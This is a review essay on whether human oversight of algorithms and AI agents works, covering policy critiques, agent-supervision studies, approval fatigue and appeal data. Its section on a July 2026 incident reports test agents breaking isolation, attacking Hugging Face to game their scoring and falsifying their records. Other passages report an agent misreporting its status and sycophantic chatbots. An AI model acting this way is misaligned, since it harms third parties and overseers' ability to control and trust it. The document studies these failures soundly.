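Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that cases like these are to be expected. He examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight and found that hardly any cited evidence that it works. In his view, it mostly does not, and such policies also do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed systems that officials would otherwise have to improve or abandon.

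Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, the ruling that let judges use COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. He points out that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway. In his view, the court had little evidence for allowing COMPAS with a human overseer when it would not allow it without one.

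The argument is strong against a policy that requires only a human presence. It is weaker against oversight in general, because Green defines oversight as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. That definition excludes an analyst who tracks rejection rates or an inspector who can withdraw a system. It does cover the call workers in Allegheny County, who did better than his survey of the evidence would suggest.

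Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize the practice of describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering, where a robot's sensors send signals to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A system that decides on loans or benefits has no such return path, so the phrase leaves the person's role unclear. They suggest asking whether the person has any effect on decisions, and whether there is evidence of it. If there is none, the claim is probably humanwashing.

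That test is sensible but hard to pass. Poland's job centres would clearly have failed it, and so would an honest office that has never measured its reviewers. Wilson and colleagues' argument is about wording, and they did not survey how often companies make such claims without evidence.

Green also objects that naming an official as the safeguard lets an agency take credit for the technology when it works and discipline the official when it doesn't. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that face recognition had not failed, although he had himself put its error rate at 96%. Green holds that the people who chose this system for Detroit were more responsible than the detective who used it.

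That puts the official in what Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". She argues that control over automated systems has spread among many people and machines, while the law and the public still focus on one person at the controls. That person often gets control only in an emergency. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Elish says jumping in at the last minute is something "humans do not do well", and gives the crash of an Air France airliner as an example.

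The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator was not powerless, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for watching a video. It was unfair that Uber faced no charge, because it knew that operators' attention would lapse and removed the second operator. An official in the Dutch tax office would better fit the description of a crumple zone, since she could not see what was wrong with the scores.

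### Oversight built on distrust

Johann Laux accepts most of this evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he grants that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies have long had the same problem with politicians and judges, so they assume that people in power will sometimes fail. They limit terms of office, have several people decide together, require reasons, divide powers, publish records and let courts review decisions. Laux proposes treating overseers of AI the same way.

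In a benefits office, this could mean that a caseworker records why she accepted or overrode a score, a colleague decides a sample of her cases again without seeing her decisions, and staff rotate out of the role before they grow used to the machine. The office would also publish its override and error rates. These measures would help the office find out when her attention lapses, so it wouldn't have to depend on her being unusually vigilant.

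The cases also show limits to this remedy. Uber's reviewers already decided in pairs, and the Dutch families could go to court, but for years that did not help them. Safeguards of this kind work only if the second person has different information or incentives from the first. They also cost money, and a city that adopted a scoring system to save on staff may not want to spend the savings on supervising the people who review its scores.

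Laux and Green both want to move the burden from the individual to the institution. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. Without that evidence, Green would not let the system run, whereas Laux's principles could apply to a system already in use, even if nobody has yet measured how its overseers err.

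Sterz and colleagues also point to overseers who have caught automated errors. Some of the clearest successes come from settings where the person had information separate from the machine's. The Allegheny call workers had the caller's own words and the original records. The officials who checked matches in the EU's passenger-data scheme rejected at least five out of six. They had criteria to check against, and they found errors so often that they had reason to keep looking. By contrast, the operator in Tempe had been in the car for about 19 minutes, on a quiet road, with nothing to correct.

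## How people supervise AI agents

The call workers in Allegheny County and the clerks in Polish job centres each had one result to accept or reject. The overseer of an AI agent often has no single result to judge, because the agent's work may consist of hundreds of small actions, few of which look like decisions that need review.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of checking everything an agent does with a "secretary agent". The head of a research group lets it sort her mail, write routine replies, arrange meetings and turn down unimportant requests, and it deals with dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 and she takes a minute and a half to check each, checking takes the whole hour, and she may save no time by using the agent.

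Suppose she looks through the week's results on Friday instead. She may find that most of the people the agent turned away were students who wanted to discuss their work, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled the calendar. Each refusal was reasonable by itself, but she would never have agreed to the pattern, and the students have now gone a week without help. The agent may also have sent an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had a plausible reason to ask for it, and she cannot get the copies back.

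The case for oversight assumes that a supervisor will notice bad outputs and correct them soon enough. She can do this with an agent by approving every step, but then she gains nothing by delegating. If she checks only the result, she keeps the benefit of delegating but may find mistakes too late to correct them.

### Errors that enter early

How late people discover an agent's error depends on when it occurred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together. Half the errors occurred before the run was 18% complete, and the median gap between an error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The gap is partly due to how the researchers defined visible failure, which was usually the final wrong output. That definition doesn't affect the finding that errors often occurred early.

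In one run, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked the run at turn 10 could have seen the mistake, but someone who read only the last message would have wrongly concluded that Alex was slow to answer.

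As in this run, the record in 72% of the failures contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This is mildly encouraging for human oversight, because a person who read the right passage in time would have seen evidence of the error. But stopping the agent would often not have been enough. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been sufficient in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restarted agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

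An AI model annotated the records and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. The sample contains only failures, so it shows where errors arise but not how often agents make them.

### Approving each step

Some agents ask for permission as they work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action. Like a low override rate, that figure does not by itself show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with the agent, and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

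An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding human review of every request to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%.

Anthropic produced these figures itself and published them to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something broke, although they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, so readers cannot tell whether it did better overall. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked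 for. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode, found that it missed far more than the 17% of dangerous actions Anthropic had reported at the time, particularly because it did not monitor edits to files. The test used requests whose scope or risk was deliberately unclear, so it measured performance on hard cases. Responding to the newer figures on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but he wants more independent confirmation that the automated check will. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage.

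Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off approval requests altogether or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Experience seems to make people more willing to skip approvals. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

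The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms used for other systems, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The figures fit that interpretation, but they do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments or what has happened since auto mode spread. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default, mainly because it stops to ask less often.

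People still seem to pay some attention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts, compared with 3% of its requests about single actions. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, while requests to run commands can come dozens of times in an afternoon and concern details.

### How developers supervise their agents

Interviews with programmers help explain the difference. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four stages of work: setting an agent's permissions and standing instructions, drafting a plan with it, watching it work, and reviewing what it produced.

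Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it was running, and the rest only skimmed it. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long. They could work this way partly because they split their work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly and that they could test separately. Agents now carry out much longer tasks, so these habits from 2025 may no longer be safe.

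Reviewing the finished work was the main form of oversight, and it was hard, because people understand code less well when somebody else has written it. If a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts too, and the whole review had to start again. One participant still read and approved every line. Others used shortcuts:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
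- They took a passed test as proof that the code was right, sometimes when the agent had written the test.
- They glanced over the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent where they knew too little to judge. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to read. That is fair to the developers, who had deadlines, but the shortcuts fail in predictable situations. For example, the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner was supposed to ask a colleague a question. A supervisor who approved that plan and assumed the agent had followed it would have missed the error.

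Reviewers also have difficulty with tasks other than coding. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer.

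The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. They recognised 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements, along with the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. It usually was, but the agent had carried out one step incorrectly.

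The last study compared an improved version of the checklist with the ordinary display. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a study. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), so staff would probably tell an employer that it helped them.

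Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and one decided that five tuna recipes out of six were good enough. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. This matters for the user's autonomy, because an agent that silently fills in missing details makes small choices the user never knew were open.

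### Who catches the errors in a mixed team

People supervise AI agents better when they can check the agents' work against something other than the agents' own account. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded everything that one scientist and a team of AI agents wrote to each other during three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Over more than 50 hours in total, the agents operated an X-ray instrument, analysed the images and chose where on the sample to measure next. The researchers then used AI models to label who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error.

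| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that the scientist caught in others' work, as a share of all corrections | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| Errors that the coordinating agent caught in others' work, as a share of all corrections | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| Share of the specialised agents' corrected errors that the scientist caught | 12% | 12% | 26% |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text. The coordinating agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors, more than any other participant, and caught many of its own. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

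The scientist caught errors by checking whether the results made sense. In one case, the scientist had told the agents that measurements could be as close together as 0.01 millimetres, and the coordinating agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The agents had checked the code and the logs, but when the scientist looked at a map of the results, the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid because the program was ignoring the setting. The Allegheny call workers had a similar advantage. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, noticing once that they had been given the wrong data folder and once that a value was ten times too large or too small.

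The percentages do not measure how well the team caught errors, because the record contains only errors that the scientist or the agents eventually caught. The results also come from one expert scientist. Human annotators checked samples of the reconstructed sequences and confirmed between 62% and 86% of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. OpenAI had neither planned nor asked for this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the records, and they describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents'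 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could pass by cheating. The people responsible for the test had not foreseen that some tasks would be impossible, or that agents which could not pass honestly would look for another way. They also had not expected agents with separate tasks to work together, with some risking failure on their own task to gain information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their task.

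Inspecting the agents' actions afterwards was also difficult. Agents had tried to falsify the records of what they did, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. Because there were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

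The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and started the attack on 11 July. A supervisor who checked their activity every day would have had several chances to stop it, but only if they had thought to look for messages between agents that weren't supposed to communicate. A supervisor who read one agent's work at a time could easily have missed how large the project had become.

METR has also reviewed how another developer, Anthropic, judges such risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards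 and training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, oversight is not yet the main reason the risk is low, and the protection from limited abilities will shrink as the models improve.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety ahead of ethics and helpfulness when they conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so people need to be able to correct them.

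This goes further than the European argument, which starts from systems that people cannot see into or predict. Anthropic also worries about a model that behaves as its training shaped it but has the wrong values as a result. It makes sense to want every model to accept correction, because one with bad values could do great harm by resisting it, and one with good values would usually lose little by accepting it. But Claude learns to accept oversight through the same training that may have given it flawed values, so people also need limits that hold whether or not the model cooperates.

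### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the supervisor's work to before the agent starts. They take the idea partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machines into five tasks: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Monitoring is the task that people do worst over long periods and that agents make most laborious. Baum and colleagues would therefore have supervisors put more effort into planning and instructing beforehand, and into learning afterwards. For the secretary agent, this anticipatory oversight would work roughly as follows.

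1. **Specify.** The group leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it where the rules run out, and when it must ask her. She might allow it to decline invitations from strangers, forbid it to send out unpublished work, tell it that teaching students matters more than publicity, and require it to ask before it refuses the same student twice. She can try out a draft on simulated mail first.
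2. **Let the agent act.** It works within these limits without approval for each message. Some limits depend on its training, and others are technical barriers that hold regardless of how it is disposed to behave.
3. **Escalate.** If the agent meets one of the conditions for asking, or if a separate monitor detects one, it hands the matter to her.
4. **Inspect.** She looks for patterns across many actions, such as who received refusals, as well as at single messages.
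5. **Revise.** She changes the instructions and starts again.

A manager does something similar with a new employee, but the employee arrives with professional training, picks up the office's unwritten rules and can say whether he has understood. Baum and colleagues think an agent can't be relied on to do any of this, so the group leader has to spell out things she would never need to tell a human secretary. Inspection helps her find out what those things are. For example, she may realize how strongly she feels about student meetings only when she sees a week without any.

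The approach rests on a philosophical account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who argued that meaningful human control of a machine has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system continuously.

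An AI system can track a person's immediate reasons but not their more distant ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary agent has the same fault when it respects every calendar entry but neglects the students. The group leader can test for this by changing the agent's instructions to say that students come first. If it still refuses the same requests, it is not tracking that reason, however sensible each message looks.

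The July incident clearly failed the first condition, because hundreds of agents responded to their beliefs about the scoring rather than to what the testers wanted. Whether the incident met the second is less clear, because OpenAI's staff were in a position to bear responsibility but did not fully understand what the agents could do together.

Tracking also explains fairly precisely how oversight can protect the autonomy of someone who uses an agent. The agent carries out her choices if it responds to her plans and values, and otherwise replaces them. This does not protect the student, because the agent was supposed to track his reasons only through the group leader's. Baum and colleagues address his case through responsibility. They hold that the group leader must answer to people her agent has harmed by explaining and justifying the instructions it was given, even if she took every reasonable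 precaution. She need not accept blame if she has a good justification or excuse. If the agent ignored sound instructions, its provider must answer too, and neither party's duty reduces the other's.

This puts less blame on the supervisor than Elish's "moral crumple zone" does, because she may owe only an honest explanation. The student also benefits, but only if he can find out that an agent turned him down and has a recognised way to complain. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme provides neither. The AI Act would probably not help him, because an assistant that answers mail is not normally a high-risk system. For high-risk agents, Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight can satisfy Article 14 of the Act.

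### Behaviour that no rule anticipated

AI agents need supervisors partly because their behaviour is unpredictable, and people can't write rules against behaviour they haven't imagined. Baum and colleagues accept that no set of instructions will be complete, but they argue that the instructions can improve with each round of inspection. They add that an agent can ask for help when a case is new, uncertain or important, even if nobody foresaw the details.

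The first part of that answer, revision, works for the second student but not for the first. It suits mistakes that are small, frequent and reversible, such as a declined meeting, because the supervisor can learn from them without much harm. It does little for a leaked manuscript. The second part depends on the agent, or a separate monitor, recognising that a case is unusual. The agent that guessed the price of a child's ticket did not stop to ask. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted many such assumptions at the planning stage, and that an agent that asked about all of them would overburden its user. Frequent requests can also lead people to approve dangerous actions. By their fiftieth request, Anthropic's testers were refusing only one dangerous command in 20.

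A supervisor needs less foresight if she limits what the agent can access instead of listing what it must not do. If the secretary agent has no access to unpublished manuscripts, she does not have to imagine every pretext on which someone might ask for one. Willison prefers this approach, and it seems the most dependable form of anticipatory oversight. However, an agent without access to the manuscripts cannot help with them. Such limits can also fail in ways their designers did not expect, as when OpenAI's agents got around a barrier meant to keep them apart.

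Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if nobody can state the agent's limits, check its conduct against them and revise them in time. They also warn that written instructions and inspection records can, like a signature, create only the appearance of control.

A person's approval may still be worth requiring for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its own experiment gives some reason for doubt, because even early in a session the testers refused only about one dangerous command in six. But they were looking at single commands in the middle of other work. Users reject plans fairly often, and a supervisor could review irreversible actions the same way. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and three of them are irreversible,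 she could get an explanation of what those three will change and time to think about them.

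## Studies of the people AI decides about and advises

A human supervisor can catch an AI system's errors without giving the people it affects more control over their lives. To find out whether supervision gives them more control, researchers would have to run the same system with and without a supervisor and compare what those people could do in each case. Most have run easier studies instead. Studies of people AI decides about usually measure how fair they think the procedure is, and studies of users and professionals mostly measure how the AI affects them, not what human oversight changes.

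### How fair people think a decision is

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much a human official contributes to a decision. They gave 1,598 American online workers short descriptions of three public decisions: where the police search people for weapons, which pupils a school admits and where a refugee is settled. Each participant read about one way of deciding, used in all three cases, and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning any outcome.

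| Who decides | Perceived fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who sees the algorithm's assessment and always does her own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm, which nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The official in the third row is close to a nominal overseer. Participants were told that she only sometimes analysed a case herself, but they still rated her procedure about as fair as a fully human one, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Adding her to the algorithm raised its fairness score by 0.20, while replacing the algorithm with an official who did all the work raised it by 0.25. A city that mainly wants people to accept its system could therefore get most of the benefit from an official who rarely opens a file,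 even though she makes no difference to the claimants whose files she doesn't open.

After Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for how accurate participants thought each procedure was, the procedure with a nominal official scored slightly below the fully human one, but the difference was only marginally significant. All the differences were small, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment separates the effect of a human's involvement from the effect of the algorithm, but it measured only the opinions of people with nothing at stake.

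Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people find human decisions fairer. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, found 14 studies that compared human and algorithmic decisions, with ambiguous results. Some of the conflict probably comes from what people expect of the particular humans involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer if they had seen a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few black officers. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study of 223 people, the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was, but the type of model and the source of the data did not.

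Interviews and laboratory sessions give a better idea of what people miss when a machine decides. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), participants thought aloud about automated decisions, including one that rejected an employee for promotion. Many found the use of an algorithm impersonal or undignified, and one objected that "there's no sense of negotiation". Having an official sign the rejection without speaking to the employee would not address that objection.

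People also cannot reliably judge how fairly a system treats them. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes two versions of an experiment in which some participants faced a biased model. In one version, the bias had no reliable effect on how fair they rated the model. In the other, it reliably lowered their ratings, with average scores as low as 17.3 in one group, compared with 19.4 under a fair model.

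Human involvement can also make people more willing to use a system without making it safer. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if a human could adjust its recommendations. The human monitors were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the ones with large errors, they tended to change them by less. The final predictions were slightly less accurate with the monitors than without them, although the difference could be due to chance.

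### A human decider or a right to appeal

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and what an applicant could do about it. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to the chance that a job seeker chose a system. Such estimates can show how much people would give up to have a human involved, which fairness ratings don't.

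| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions | 28.7 |
| The AI screens applicants, then a human decides among those who pass | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
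| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants thus valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. The second row shows that this preference may depend little on whether the human can protect them from the AI's errors. If the AI screens first, the human never sees the people it rejects, so she can't help a qualified applicant it turns down. Yet job seekers liked that arrangement only three points less than the one in which she could see everybody, and the gap did not grow as the AI's errors became more common.

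Applicants did not value an appeal more when 30% of qualified people were wrongly rejected than when 10% were, and the same was true of the audit and the option of a human evaluation. If they valued these only as ways to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate, when there would have been three times as many mistakes to correct. The finding fits the view that people want standing in a decision about themselves as well as the right result. Wang and colleagues point out other possible explanations, for example that applicants doubted an appeal would work in a system that makes so many mistakes.

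The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals cost no time or effort. But the experiment shows that people distinguish between having a human decide and having a right they can use themselves. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did. Wang and colleagues, who cite the same research, suggest that their own results for human involvement differ because their job seekers read about a person who makes the decision, while the earlier participants read about a person who supervises. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human supervision but does not give applicants a right to appeal.

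### Who asks for a review, and who succeeds

Records of appeals come closer to measuring actual autonomy, because a successful appeal gives someone back an option that a decision had taken away. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts, and forbids platforms to decide these complaints by automated means alone. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

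Far fewer people take a dispute to an outside body than complain to the platform itself. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and reversed their original decision in 39.1% of them, but users took only 14,989 disputes to the independent bodies that can review a platform's decision. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. People who go that far may have unusually strong cases. The bodies also sometimes lacked the disputed post. Courthouse News reports that YouTube supplied no original content to one of them during the period examined, because YouTube thought the body's privacy safeguards were inadequate.

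Private Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans require approval before they pay for many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals that year, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 93 were therefore at least partly overturned on appeal, while 885 went unchallenged. If only one in ten of those 885 was wrong, almost as many mistakes remained as appeals had corrected.

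*Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts a platform had removed. In it, 245 people had not appealed, and some said they did not know how or did not expect an answer. Appealing can also be risky. By Maynard's count, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in half a year for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

The design of the review seems to matter. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in two other insurance markets. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so patients can benefit from this second review without knowing about it. A government inspector has suggested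 that the prospect of a second review makes insurers look more carefully the first time. The markets differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison can't prove that this explains the higher reversal rate, but the explanation fits Laux's case for building distrust into institutions.

None of these records separates decisions made by AI from decisions made by people, or shows what would have happened without a human reviewer. A high success rate could also mean that reviewers correct many mistakes, that the first decisions were careless or, in health insurance, that a doctor had left out a document and supplied it on appeal.

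An American programme combines AI with compulsory human review. Since January 2026, patients on traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private companies handle the requests using AI and earn a share of what Medicare saves. A clinician must review every refusal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that the regulator sent in the first three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and another had sent no decision letters at all. A third had sent blank or incomplete ones, and the regulator questioned its pattern of refusals.

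The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The warnings do not show that anyone lost necessary care, but they do show how even a careful review by a clinician can fail to protect a patient, who can't contest a refusal if the letter never arrives or is blank. The companies lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this gives them a reason to be careful only if patients can appeal.

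### Conversations in which users hand over their judgement

A person who asks a chatbot for advice makes the decision himself, but the chatbot's influence on it can be hard to notice, whereas a claimant knows that someone has made a decision about him. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper counts a conversation as disempowering if it moves a user towards false beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not really his own, or actions that do not fit his values. The last two criteria are close to Frankfurt's question of whether a person's motives are his own.

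The researchers could seldom see what a user truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. AI models read the conversations and rated this potential from none to severe. The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude had confirmed what a user already believed, and seldom because it had made something up. Severe potential for users to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

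In a typical case where a user handed over a value judgment, the user described a partner or colleague and asked for a verdict. Claude called the person toxic or manipulative and said what to do, and the user rarely disagreed. In a typical case where a user handed over an action, Claude wrote a complete message to a lover or relative and the user sent it more or less unchanged. Asking for such help is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may defer to others willingly, and a draft may help someone who struggles to write say what they mean.

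The researchers found signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. In 0.048%, users had adopted a false belief and in many cases seemed to have acted on it, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that did not fit their values. Some who had sent messages Claude wrote regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of a user clearly adopting a value judgement that was not their own, but they could detect one only if the user realised it and said so in the same conversation. The true rates are therefore probably higher. The ratings are also approximate, since the test of their accuracy counted how often the model came within one level of a human rater on a four-level scale.

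*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when those actions involved deception or were illegal. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to. After eight rounds, those with the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

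The flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so users had less to reason with. Still, becoming surer that one is right doesn't necessarily mean losing autonomy, and some of the participants may have been right. The experiment measured people's intentions, not whether they actually apologized. It also compared one AI with another, so it can't show whether people would have judged their conflicts better without any AI. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which both single messages from an AI and longer conversations reliably changed people's beliefs.

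### When the user is the only overseer

In most of these conversations, only the user can notice and reject a bad answer, and the user is also the person it influences. If a scoring system misjudges a claimant, it has at least not distorted the official's own judgement. But if a chatbot persuades a user that his sister is manipulating him, he will find its next answer about her more convincing, and the more strongly it influences him, the less likely he is to notice.

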